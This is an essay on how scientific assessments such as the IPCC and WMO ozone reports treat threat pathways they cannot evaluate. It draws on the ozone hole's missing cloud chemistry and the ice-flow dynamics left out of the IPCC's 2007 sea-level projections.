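# How international scientific assessments should treat threat pathways they cannot evaluate

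## How scientific assessments work and how a threat drops out of them

A scientific assessment is a report in which an appointed group of experts judges the existing evidence on a question, without doing new research. The experts read what others have published, decide how far to believe it, and write up their conclusions in a form that decision-makers such as ministers and regulators can use. Governments have drawn on such reports about the ozone layer, climate change, the effects of nuclear war and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

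The experts sometimes meet a threat pathway (a specific chain of causes that could lead to serious harm) that they cannot judge. Perhaps no model reproduces it, nobody has measured it, or specialists disagree about whether it is real. If the finished report gives no judgement of how likely the harm is or how large it would be, the pathway is unassessed, whether or not the authors mention the gap. Panels have handled such pathways in different ways.

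### Who writes an assessment, and from what

The main example here is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988 and which now has 195 member governments. A slide at the IPCC's *Workshops on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems and on Methods of Assessment* (2026) distinguishes assessments from reviews and syntheses. A review analyses and summarises a literature, and a synthesis integrates it to make it more useful. An assessment is "synthesis with a purpose" and combines data, models, assumptions and expert judgement to inform policy. Because this involves judgement, two panels could read the same papers correctly and still arrive at different findings.

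Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a scoping meeting drafts an outline, and the member governments then decide whether to produce the report and agree its scope. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. The elected officers of each working group (the IPCC has three, for physical science, impacts and mitigation) choose the authors, who work unpaid. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Finally, government delegates approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line and accept the long chapters behind it as a whole.

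Under the same procedures, authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may use reports from governments, industry and research institutes if they check the quality, but they may not use blogs, broadcasts or personal communications. The IPCC's governing principles (IPCC, 2013) also require "all best endeavours to reach consensus". Where consensus fails, differing scientific views, including a minority view about a danger, are supposed to appear in the document itself.

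These rules give the reports authority. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the reports' weight with governments to the hundreds of experts who write them and to the approval of every member state. Olivier Leclerc writes that the IPCC's procedures also strengthen its legitimacy and credibility when critics attack both. But the rules admit a claim only once someone has published it and enough of the report's authors accept it, so a possibility that is new, odd or hard to study can fail either test and be left out.

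### Five reasons a pathway goes unassessed

One reason a threat pathway drops out of an assessment is that it lies outside the mandate, which has little to do with the science. An IPCC report has to fit the outline that governments agreed. When they approved the outline of a 2027 report on how to account for carbon dioxide removal, they left out ocean-based methods such as ocean alkalinity enhancement (making seawater more alkaline so that it takes up more carbon dioxide) and sent them to an expert meeting, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*. This omission concerns a technology, and nobody claims that it removed a threat from the report, but a hazard missing from an outline would be left out in the same way. The limits of the mandate can also be political. *Governmental Approval*, a study of how governments take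 part in the IPCC, records that some of them have opposed even references to "fossil fuel".

A pathway can fall within an assessment's mandate and still have no literature that the rules admit. Every report has a cut-off date, and work that misses it can wait for a later assessment, as the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, explained in the Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*. A cycle takes five to seven years. Knowledge that nobody turns into papers may wait longer. In a March 2026 review of its rules, the IPCC (2026) noted that it had no guidance on how authors could incorporate Indigenous and local knowledge. If herders see frozen ground collapse in a way that no field team has described, the report's authors have nothing to cite. Governments are fighting over publication dates partly because India, Kenya and others want more time for scientists in poorer countries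 to get their work in. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that the October 2026 plenary in Addis Ababa ended without a decision, the sixth failure since 2024.

In other cases, researchers have published papers on a threat, but no usable model of it exists. The IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise left out future rapid changes in ice flow, which the models of the time could not reproduce. When a panel's main result is a range computed from models, a process that no model includes has no obvious place in it.

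Disagreement among experts can also keep a threat out of an assessment. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), an article written mostly by former IPCC authors, describes the panel's attempt to put a money value on climate damage for its 1995 report. The economists could not agree on a discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. The dispute over how to value a human life in rich and poor countries was even deeper. Governments and authors concluded that global costs and benefits could not yet be compared objectively. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2011 that no such estimate could be objective, because the most extreme outcomes would dominate it and people could put numbers on those only when it was too late to avoid them.

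Weitzman's argument is about the remaining reason, a lack of observations. Nuclear war is the extreme case. Researchers can model the smoke from hundreds of burning cities and its effect on the climate, but no one has measured such an event, so they cannot check the models at full scale.

The reasons for leaving out a threat overlap, and a panel may not say which one applied. The reason matters because a lack of agreement means that at least some specialists take the pathway seriously, while a pathway outside the mandate could be dangerous or not. The remedies also differ. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* distinguishes uncertainty that obtainable evidence would reduce from uncertainty where scientists can name the evidence they need but cannot get it with reasonable effort or in reasonable time. Sometimes they cannot even name it. A missing ice model is probably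 a case of obtainable evidence. For nuclear smoke, scientists can easily name the full-scale data they need but cannot get them.

### What "unlikely" and "low confidence" mean

The IPCC uses two scales for what it does assess, and readers easily confuse them. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, and the panel kept the same approach for its sixth report.

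Likelihood is a probability. Each term stands for a range:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). Some ranges contain others, so anything very likely is also likely. For example, the IPCC's *Illustrating concepts of low-likelihood outcomes* gives climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, a likely range of 2.5°C to 4.0°C and a very likely range of 2.0°C to 5.0°C. That leaves up to a 10% chance that the true value lies outside the wider range.

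Confidence describes how well founded a finding is and is not expressed as a number. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both grades, with some discretion, to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence levels in older reports need to be read with care. The IPCC's guidance for its 2001 report attached probabilities to them (0–5% for "very low", 33–67% for "medium"), and the working groups still followed different practices in the 2007 report, as the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) records.

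Take an invented sentence: "The ice shelf will break up before 2100."

- "It is *unlikely* that the ice shelf will break up before 2100." The authors have made a judgement, normally with high confidence behind it, and they put the probability somewhere between zero and 33%. The top of that range is one chance in three, which nobody would accept for a bridge.
- "The ice shelf will break up before 2100 (*low confidence*)." This is the best statement the authors can make, on a weak basis, and new findings could overturn it. It does not follow that they have high confidence in the opposite.
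- "The panel did *not assess* whether the ice shelf will break up before 2100." The authors have made no judgement. For all the reader can tell from this sentence, the probability could be 1% or 90%.

In everyday English all three can sound like reassurance. Only "unlikely" offers any, and less than it seems to.

The guidance note lets authors report on a process nobody can measure instead of treating it as "not assessed". Where a process is poorly known or "not amenable to measurement", Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to withhold a confidence level, report how much evidence and agreement there is, and explain what governs the process. But they also want findings with low or very low confidence reserved for "areas of major concern". An author who has not been able to evaluate a pathway may well not know whether it is of major concern, and so can leave it out in good conscience.

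Since its sixth report, the IPCC has used the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities that go into it, or how to value the possible outcomes. This describes many pathways that panels leave unassessed for lack of a model, observations or agreement.

### What a panel can write instead

The easiest option is to say nothing about the threat. This has the benefit of keeping speculation out of a document that governments will quote for years. But readers won't learn that there was a threat to consider, and they can't tell a threat that the assessors examined and found negligible from one they never looked at. They may therefore assume that the probability is zero.

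A panel can instead exclude the pathway from its range and add a caveat naming the omitted process. Readers then know that the range is incomplete and, if the panel is careful, whether it is too high or too low. But the caveat can be lost when someone reuses the range, as when a planner copies it into a spreadsheet that has no column for omissions.

An assessment can devote a passage to a pathway without assigning it a probability. The passage describes how the harm would unfold, what would drive it and what early signs to look for, sometimes as a storyline (a physically consistent account with no probability attached). This can help someone designing a flood barrier, who may mainly want to know at what water level it fails and whether the sea could physically reach that level. But readers still want a number. When the IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios in 2000, its authors came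 under pressure to name the most likely one. They refused because they thought any such probability would mislead, given how unpredictable technology and society are. A reader left without a number may well supply one, which can be too high if the account is vivid or too low if it is dry.

Assessors can sometimes use indirect evidence to set a bound on a threat even when they cannot model the process behind it. For example, a glacier cannot add more water to the sea than it holds, however it breaks up. Readers can use a bound to see how bad the outcome could be or what they can safely rule out. But a bound can be too wide to be useful, and a hurried reader can mistake the worst case for a forecast. It also depends on the assumption used to set it. If the glacier turns out to be thicker than surveys suggested, the upper limit will be higher.

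Expert elicitation, which goes furthest, is a structured procedure for getting numerical probabilities from people where data or models do not supply them. The organisers begin with a question precise enough that two experts cannot read it differently. Each expert then answers alone, commonly with a low, a middle and a high value, and gives reasons. The organisers combine the answers, in some versions giving more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. Working alone matters because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors about this tendency and propose that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts.

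Decision-makers can use the resulting number, but its weakness is that it looks just like a measured one. Experts also tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from fundamentally misunderstanding a system, and asking more experts does not help if they share the misunderstanding. For this or a similar reason, the guidance note says that authors who present a full probability distribution, whether from a formal survey of experts or from statistics, should have high or very high confidence in it. A pathway that modellers could not model will seldom meet that standard. The IPCC has not always applied the standard strictly, though. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* points out that the panel's latest sea-level projections include probabilities with only medium confidence, which the panel states alongside them. The article also cites critics who think the IPCC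 relies too much on quantified probabilities where the evidence does not support them, and pays too little attention to the extremes.

None of these treatments is best everywhere, so each case should be judged by which treatment would have served readers best, given only what was known then. The IPCC applies a similar standard to itself. Its error protocol covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote, and excludes anything that became known after the literature cut-off. By that standard, whether a threat later proved real does not determine whether a panel was right to leave it out. The judgment depends on which papers the authors had, and on how different wording could have helped a reader who had to make a decision the following year.

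## The ozone hole and the reactions missing from the models

Ozone is a form of oxygen found mostly in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise harm people, animals and plants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could carry chlorine into the stratosphere and destroy some of this ozone. Over the next decade several expert panels estimated how much ozone would be lost, but their models left out the reactions that were already destroying it over Antarctica.

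### How chlorine destroys ozone

CFCs barely dissolve in rain and react with nothing in the lower air, so they survive long enough to drift upwards. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Susan Solomon (1999), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, a history by one of the chemists involved, describes the cycle that follows:

1. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
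2. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The cycle destroys ozone and releases the chlorine atom, which can then react again. If the cycle repeats 10,000 times before something interrupts it, a gas present at parts per billion can control the concentration of one present at parts per million.

Chlorine stops destroying ozone while it is bound in hydrogen chloride (HCl) or chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), neither of which attacks ozone. Chemists call these compounds reservoirs because they store chlorine and release it slowly. Hydrogen chloride releases its chlorine when it reacts with a hydroxyl radical (OH), and chlorine nitrate does so when sunlight splits it. The damage to ozone therefore depends on how much of the chlorine is active at any moment rather than stored in reservoirs.

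By the mid-1980s, a model of stratospheric chemistry could include about 150 reactions among 50 substances, according to Cox, DeMore and colleagues in *Stratospheric Chemistry*, a chapter of the 1985 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and NASA. These were gas-phase reactions, which occur between molecules colliding freely in the air. In these calculations, chlorine did the most damage to ozone at an altitude of about 40 kilometres, well above the bulk of the ozone, so the loss from the whole column of air was small. Nothing in these calculations suggested that Antarctica would be different from elsewhere. Solomon writes that before 1985 scientists expected ozone losses of a few per cent to become observable some time in the twenty-first century.

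### Estimates that fell while the loss grew

A 1977 law required US agencies to report to Congress every two years on the ozone layer. The Environmental Protection Agency turned to the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, for the science. The Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982) updated six earlier Academy reports. The figure most readers took from this series was the share of total ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC releases continued at a constant rate. It was about 16% in the 1979 report, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

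*Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, a background paper Ralph Cicerone wrote for the 1982 report, explains the first of these drops. It gave his own views, not necessarily the committee's. Laboratories had remeasured several reactions that remove hydroxyl radicals and found most of them faster than in earlier models. With the new rates, the models had less hydroxyl below 30 kilometres, so less chlorine was released from hydrogen chloride and the calculated ozone loss fell to perhaps 6%. The corrected models also matched balloon measurements of chlorine monoxide better than the old ones.

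These corrections all concerned reactions already in the models, so they could not reveal an error caused by a missing reaction. Risk analysts use the term "completeness uncertainty" for uncertainty that comes from causes left out of an analysis, whether or not anyone knows about them. Cicerone was aware of the problem. He wrote that the true loss could be higher or lower than the estimate, that nobody had yet detected chlorine nitrate in the atmosphere, and that the models had not changed conceptually since before the CFC question arose. He also expected the estimates to keep rising and falling. But a minister who compared 16% with 2–4% would probably have concluded that the threat to ozone was shrinking.

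The models also influenced where scientists looked. *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985), a summary of research paid for by CFC manufacturers, reproduces the recommendations of the Academy's 1984 report. The report called for better instruments to measure ozone at 40 kilometres, where the models put the largest percentage change, and for efforts to verify human influence to focus on the upper stratosphere. It also called the lower stratosphere "an area of great uncertainty" and recommended more work on it. The Antarctic loss was in the lower stratosphere, between about 12 and 25 kilometres. Solomon dates its beginning to around the mid-1970s, so it was growing throughout the years when the estimates fell.

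### The discovery at Halley

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported the loss in May 1985. They had a long record from Halley, a research station on the Antarctic coast, where a ground instrument measured how much ultraviolet light the ozone overhead absorbed. Scientists express the result in Dobson units, 100 of which equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. The October average at Halley fell from around 300 units in the 1960s to around 200 by 1984, a loss of about a third.

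Farman and his colleagues suggested CFCs as the cause, although no model of the time could produce a loss of this size. Satellite data soon confirmed that the depletion covered roughly the whole continent. The depletion was also seasonal. In later records from Halley, ozone is near its historical level in late August, at the end of the southern winter, and then falls steeply through September. By the mid-1990s the lowest October readings over the South Pole were near 100 units, so about two thirds of the ozone had gone.

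### The reaction on the clouds

The missing ingredient was a kind of cloud. Polar stratospheric clouds form at temperatures below about −73°C, which the Antarctic stratosphere reaches every winter. The explorer Robert Falcon Scott described an iridescent cloud in his diary in August 1911, and satellite observers published a survey of such clouds in 1982. In 1986 Solomon and her co-authors proposed that the two reservoirs react with each other on the cloud particles:

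HCl + ClONO₂ → HNO₃ + Cl₂

This turns chlorine from both reservoirs into molecular chlorine (Cl₂), which sunlight quickly splits into atoms that attack ozone. It also locks nitrogen into nitric acid (HNO₃), which uses up nitrogen dioxide. Chlorine monoxide normally returns to a reservoir by combining with nitrogen dioxide, so without it the chlorine stays active. The mechanism needs both clouds and sunlight, which explains why the hole forms in early spring. In midwinter there are clouds but hardly any light, and by summer the air is too warm for clouds.

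The ordinary chlorine cycle could not have destroyed so much ozone even then, because it needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina described a cycle in which two chlorine monoxide molecules join, and sunlight then splits the pair and releases both chlorine atoms again. Solomon credits this cycle with about 75% of the ozone removal in the hole. A cycle involving bromine accounts for about 20%.

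### What the assessors knew about surfaces

The cloud reaction was already known in 1986. Cox and colleagues had discussed it in the 1985 assessment. Chemists had known that hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react quickly in laboratory vessels, but had disagreed about whether the reaction happened in the gas or on the vessel walls. By 1985 a consensus was forming that the gas reaction was very slow and that a surface reaction produced the chlorine. Cox and colleagues correctly concluded that any effect on the stratosphere would have to come from reactions on surfaces.

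Many experimenters saw reactions on the chamber walls as a nuisance. Block and colleagues list a project at the University of California, Riverside, that used large chambers to keep wall reactions from interfering. This made sense for measuring gas-phase rates, but it excluded the important reaction from the experiment. An older project at the University of Illinois did test surfaces. The researchers coated the walls with sulphuric acid, the main ingredient of the droplets that float throughout the stratosphere, and found the reaction rates "too small to be of significance in the stratosphere". The tests were exploratory, and the summary mentions none on ice.

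Cox and colleagues approached the same question with a calculation. The rate of a surface reaction is the number of times per second that a gas molecule hits a particle, multiplied by the fraction of hits that lead to a reaction. In the middle of the stratosphere, a molecule hits a droplet only once every three hours to once a day. Chlorine atoms and hydroxyl radicals react with other gases far more often than that, so the droplets make almost no difference to them. The reservoirs react so slowly in the gas phase that even a rare surface reaction can matter. For hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, Cox and colleagues put the fraction needed for a significant effect at 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one hit in 2,000. At that fraction, a molecule that hits a droplet every 10,000 seconds would react about once in 230 days.

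That is a low threshold, and the chapter said that little was known about the actual fraction for chlorine nitrate and similar compounds. The data were not enough to tell which reactions the droplets could speed up. Yet the chapter concluded that aerosol effects "are minor and are unlikely to change our overall picture". Its summary listed slow reactions on particles among the more speculative topics and said that none of these had so far been shown to have a significant effect on ozone, though hardly anyone had done the experiments that could have shown one.

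The reservoir reactions on acid droplets were known and judged negligible, on evidence that did not justify so firm a judgement. Cox and colleagues mention polar clouds in one sentence, as an example of conditions "which may provide potential heterogeneous chemistry effects" ("heterogeneous" means taking place on a surface), but give no estimate of the reaction rate there. They therefore left the reactions on clouds unassessed, though a reader could easily have assumed that the judgement about droplets covered them. By Solomon's account, nobody had yet recognised a third pathway, the cycle in which chlorine monoxide reacts with itself.

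Given what the authors could have known, the omission of that cycle is easy to excuse. Their treatment of polar clouds is harder to defend, because they had named the reaction, the clouds and a threshold within a few pages. They could have written that they had not assessed reactions on polar clouds, that the reaction would matter on ordinary droplets if as few as one collision in 2,000 produced it, and that the fraction on ice was unknown. I doubt this would have changed any government's policy in 1985, but it would have given experimenters a number to test. Two laboratories tried the reaction on ice in 1987 and found that it took place readily.

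There were also signs that the models were incomplete. Ozone above 40 kilometres was more abundant than the models predicted, and the observed amounts of one nitrogen compound, NO₃, did not fit the known chemistry at all. Cox and colleagues wrote that something was wrong with the description of the atmosphere and that there had been "no systematic search" for missing reactions. They proposed that researchers list every known constituent of the atmosphere in a table, pair each with every other, and investigate any pair that could matter if it reacted at the highest plausible rate. Such a table might well have led someone to examine chlorine monoxide reacting with itself, but it would have revealed the cloud reaction only if it had included cloud surfaces as well as gases.

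Solomon points to another clue. In 1978 John Noxon reported that nitrogen dioxide falls off sharply towards the poles, and the 1985 assessment listed this "cliff" among the unsolved problems. The chemistry behind it is tied to that of the ozone hole, and she thinks chemists might have predicted the hole if they had understood the cliff sooner. She is judging in hindsight, though, and chemists had other unsolved problems to work on.

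### How scientists settled the question

There were three competing explanations after the discovery, and they led to different predictions. Some meteorologists thought the returning spring sun set off an upward flow, which replaced the ozone-rich air over Antarctica with ozone-poor air from below. Another group blamed high solar activity in the early 1980s, which would have produced extra nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone. The chlorine explanation required nitrogen oxides to be unusually low and chlorine monoxide unusually high.

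In August and September 1987 a research aircraft flew south from Chile into the ozone hole at an altitude of about 20 kilometres. As it entered the cold air over Antarctica, its instruments recorded a steep rise in chlorine monoxide to about one part per billion, roughly a hundred times what gas-phase theory predicted. Nitrogen oxides were low, which contradicted the solar explanation, and long-lived trace gases showed that the air was sinking, which ruled out the upward-flow explanation. Ground-based instruments at McMurdo Station found a similar excess of chlorine monoxide by a different method. At the measured concentrations, chlorine and bromine could remove virtually all the ozone at that height in 40 to 60 days. Scientists still disagreed about what the cloud particles were made of and how much air leaked into and out of the polar region, but neither dispute put the role of chlorine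 in doubt.

Governments had agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production, in September 1987, before the results of the flights were public. It was still unclear whether ozone was falling outside Antarctica. Some satellite data seemed to show a steep worldwide decline, but the instrument was deteriorating. NASA had set up the Ozone Trends Panel in 1986, with other US agencies, the WMO and the UN Environment Programme, to find out whether ozone had really declined and why. More than a hundred scientists re-examined the satellite data and the records of individual ground stations, and corrected both for instrument faults.

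The panel reported in March 1988, about a year and a half after it began. It found that the satellite had exaggerated the decline, but that some of it was real. Between 1969 and 1986, ozone over the populated northern latitudes had fallen by roughly 2–3%, and by more in winter. The panel concluded that the weight of evidence pointed to man-made chlorine as the main cause of the ozone loss over Antarctica. It was rightly more cautious about the cause in the north, which assessors in 1991 still had not clearly determined.

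In June 1985, a few weeks after the Antarctic discovery was published, Block and colleagues restated the manufacturers' position that any consensus must rest on "convincing measurements and evaluations, not theory alone" and that there was time to do the experiments without significant risk. The Trends Panel supplied such measurements. Within two weeks of its report DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments replaced the planned halving with a phase-out. The panel was not the only reason for either decision, but it answered a narrow question while the answer still mattered, without first having to review all of stratospheric chemistry.

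Surface chemistry then moved into the regular reports, and the 1991 assessment gave it a whole chapter. *Heterogeneous Processes* stated that chlorine activation in polar clouds "appears to be rapid". It expressed less certainty about acid droplets, and hope that the eruption of Mount Pinatubo that year, which had added many droplets to the stratosphere, would provide more evidence. Record ozone losses at middle latitudes followed the eruption, and Solomon attributes them to the same type of surface chemistry. The 1985 judgment of "minor" was therefore wrong for droplets as well, although Cox and colleagues had allowed that volcanoes might be an exception.

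### Rockets and burning satellites

Some possible causes of ozone loss are still poorly measured. Cicerone's 1982 list already included the space shuttle, whose boosters released hydrogen chloride. The 2018 WMO assessment put the effect of rocket launches at much less than 0.1% of total ozone, but warned that launches could increase and that the effects of soot and alumina in the exhaust were poorly understood. The 2022 edition lists more frequent civilian launches among the heightened concerns for this century. This treatment of rockets is better than the treatment of polar clouds in 1985, because readers get a present-day estimate and a warning that it may not hold.

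Satellites that burn up on re-entry are a harder case because chemists have few measurements of how readily the chlorine reservoirs react on the metal-bearing particles they leave in the upper air, some of which sink into the stratosphere. The threshold calculation of 1985 would suit this problem well. Assessors could calculate how much particle surface there would have to be, and what fraction of collisions would have to lead to a reaction, to cause a given loss of ozone. They could then report whether anyone has measured either quantity.

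## Ice-sheet collapse in the IPCC's sea-level projections, 2001 to 2007

The ice on Greenland and Antarctica would raise the sea by about 64 metres if it all melted, according to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), so a loss of even 1% would matter to every port in the world. In 2001 the IPCC judged a rapid loss from West Antarctica very unlikely before 2100. By 2007 glaciers on both ice sheets had sped up, and the IPCC declined to say how likely a rapid loss was. The 2007 report still included a table of sea-level projections. Its highest figure was lower than the one from 2001, and some readers took this as good news.

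### How faster flow raises the sea

An ice sheet gains mass from snow and loses it by melting at the surface and by flowing into the sea. The interior moves slowly and drains through fast channels called ice streams and outlet glaciers. Many of these end in an ice shelf, a floating slab still attached to the ice on land. The shelf already displaces its own weight in water, so the sea hardly rises when it melts. But the shelf rubs against the sides of its bay and catches on humps in the seabed, and this friction slows the glaciers behind it. If the shelf goes, the following can happen:

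1. Warm seawater thins the shelf from below, or meltwater on top forces its crevasses open until it breaks up.
2. With less friction to hold them back, the glaciers behind it flow faster and become thinner.
3. More ice crosses the grounding line, the place where the ice lifts off the rock and begins to float. This ice was on land before, so it raises the sea.
4. The thinner ice near the grounding line also floats off its bed, and the line retreats inland. The glacier loses the friction of that stretch of bed and speeds up again.

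West Antarctica worries glaciologists most because the bulk of its ice rests on rock below sea level and could float if it thinned enough. The glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that global warming could destroy this ice sheet. The IPCC thought in 2001 that its loss could raise the sea by 6 metres.

Scientists observed parts of this sequence. The Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up in early 2002, and the glaciers that had fed it accelerated. Glaciers flowing into the Amundsen Sea, from a part of West Antarctica with only small ice shelves, sped up within a few years, and the IPCC noted in 2007 that the effect reached about 150 kilometres inland.

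The computer models of the time could not reproduce any of this. Modellers had designed them for the slow ice of the interior and assumed that outlet glaciers could not change speed quickly. One of the main models of Antarctica's long-term future had no ice streams. Michiel van den Broeke (2007), in the editorial *Antarctica and the IPCC*, wrote that no existing model could simulate the break-up of the Peninsula's shelves or the acceleration that followed. Later slides for a scientific talk, *Ice-sheet processes*, said that glaciologists still needed continental models with ice streams and shelves, and a way to calculate melting under the shelves from the temperature of the wider ocean.

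Researchers did have simpler models of single glaciers. In one set of experiments, they reduced the friction at the front of Pine Island Glacier once. The model glacier sped up quickly but settled into a new steady state within a few decades. The real glacier's acceleration might therefore have been a temporary adjustment. But the experiments did not let the grounding line keep retreating, so they could not rule out that the acceleration was the start of a self-sustaining retreat.

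### From "very unlikely" to no judgement

The IPCC's 2001 *Working Group I* volume gave several reasons not to expect a collapse soon. Measurements on one large ice stream suggested that friction along its sides held it back and that the shelf in front did little to restrain it. Some shelves on the Antarctic Peninsula had already broken up as the air warmed, but those of West Antarctica would not be threatened in the same way until the air warmed by another 10°C. Nobody had conclusive evidence that the ice sheet as a whole was adding much to sea level.

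The IPCC authors also had estimates from two expert panels. An international panel surveyed by David Vaughan and John Spouge gave a 98% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet would not collapse within a century, with collapse defined as adding at least 10 millimetres a year to sea level. It gave a 5% chance that the ice sheet would raise sea level by more than half a metre by 2100, and the same chance that it would gain enough ice to lower sea level by over 40 centimetres. An earlier American panel had given a 5% chance of a rise of 16 centimetres or more. The authors called the two results "broadly consistent", although the half-metre figure is about three times the American one.

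The term "very unlikely" was based on reasons and probabilities, and it fits a 5% chance of half a metre of sea-level rise. But the Third Assessment Report left West Antarctic collapse out of its upper limit for total sea-level rise, 88 centimetres. An engineer designing a sea wall to withstand anything with a one-in-twenty chance would have needed to allow for that half metre, and would have found it only deep in the chapter.

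Events from 2002 onward undermined the reasoning behind the earlier judgement. The 2007 report recalled that judgement and said that the new observations had "again raised the possibility" of larger changes than the models projected. It concluded that there were no longer good grounds for calling rapid loss unlikely, but did not conclude that it was likely.

The IPCC's 2007 report did try to set an upper bound on sea-level rise from thinning Antarctic ice streams. It took the area of the ice streams that reach the sea directly or through a small shelf, 270,000 square kilometres, and supposed that all of it thinned by 2 metres a year, about as fast as the fastest-thinning glaciers in the Amundsen Sea. That would release 540 cubic kilometres of ice a year, enough to raise the sea by about 1.5 millimetres a year, or 15 centimetres in a century. The report called this an "indicative upper limit"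 for the twenty-first century. The calculation left out the ice streams behind the largest shelves, which were not thinning at the time, and assumed that no glacier would thin faster than those already observed. These assumptions were reasonable but not safe, and the report's summary for policymakers said that it could not give a likelihood, best estimate or upper bound for sea-level rise.

### What the 2007 range contained

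The summary's table covered the rise from the average of 1980–1999 to that of 2090–2099, under six scenarios of future emissions. People usually quote it as 0.18 to 0.59 metres, but no scenario has that range. The lower figure is the bottom of the lowest scenario and the higher one is the top of the highest. The chapter behind the summary gives the components, here for the scenario with the highest emissions:

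| Component | Contribution to sea level (metres) |
|---|---|
| Expansion of seawater as it warms | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| Glaciers and ice caps outside Greenland and Antarctica | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Greenland, melting minus snowfall | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Antarctica, melting minus snowfall | −0.14 to −0.03 |
| Recent extra ice flow, continued at a constant rate | 0.035 ± 0.039 |
| **Total** | **0.26 to 0.59** |
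| Not in the total: extra ice flow that grows with temperature | −0.01 to 0.17 |

The range for the total is narrower than the sum of the ranges for its components because the errors are largely independent and unlikely to all be in the same direction. The Antarctic figure is negative because warmer air brings more snow to a continent too cold for much melting.

The summary's column heading described the range as "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". This excluded only future changes, so the range still included the effect of the recent acceleration in ice flow. The IPCC attributed all of Antarctica's ice loss in 1993–2003 and half of Greenland's to that acceleration, and assumed that this loss would continue at the same rate for a century.

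They also calculated two alternatives. If the acceleration was a temporary adjustment that faded over about a hundred years, the projected rise would be 2 centimetres smaller. If it grew in proportion to global temperature, the top of the range would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher, depending on the scenario. They stressed that they could not say which of the three cases was more likely, but the possible increase was much larger than the possible decrease, and the summary would have been more useful if it had said so. The chapter lists the figures for growing ice flow directly beneath the total. The summary leaves that row out of its table and describes it in a paragraph below, so anyone who copied only the table omitted those figures.

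Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist who had been in the German delegation at the approval meeting, also objected to the constant term in a blog post, *The IPCC sea level numbers* (2007). He argued that it had no scientific basis, since ice flow almost certainly varies. His delegation proposed removing the term from the table, which would have lowered the range slightly and made clear what it included. Nobody supported the proposal. One reason the IPCC authors gave was that they could not recalculate the numbers quickly.

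Two other omissions were unrelated to ice flow. Warming makes land and ocean absorb less of the carbon dioxide that people emit, which causes further warming. The summary's temperature projections included this feedback and reached 6.4°C, but the sea-level projections printed beside them left it out and covered warming only up to 5.2°C. Rahmstorf estimated that covering the full temperature range would have added roughly 15 centimetres to the top of the sea-level range. The models also underestimated past sea-level rise, giving 1.2 millimetres a year for 1961–2003 when the observed rate was 1.8. The chapter acknowledged that this might mean the projections were too low. Rahmstorf says that he and others tried unsuccessfully to get the mismatch into the summary.

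The clearest warning came later in 2007, when *21st century global changes*, a part of the report that combined the work of all three working groups, said that the upper values "are not to be considered upper bounds". Readers of the February summary had to infer this from a statement that no upper bound could be given.

### Why the range seemed to shrink

Newspapers compared the IPCC's maximum projected sea-level rise of 88 centimetres in 2001 with its maximum of 59 in 2007. Rahmstorf showed that the difference shrinks from 29 centimetres to 3 when the two figures are put on the same basis. The 2001 figure included 18 centimetres for uncertainty about land ice, and without it the models' maximum was 70. The 2001 projections ran to 2100, and ending them in 2095, as the 2007 report did, lowers the maximum to 65. They also covered 95% of model results, while the 2007 projections covered 90%,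 and adjusting for this lowers the maximum to 62.

For each scenario, the middle of the 2007 range was within 10% of the 2001 average, and IPCC authors told delegates that the new central estimates were slightly higher on a like-for-like basis. The range became narrower because the authors, who had become less sure about the ice, moved that uncertainty out of the range and into the text. The chapter is confusing on this point because it says that the uncertainty had been reduced, then says in the next sentence that the 2001 report would have had similar ranges if it had treated uncertainties in the same way.

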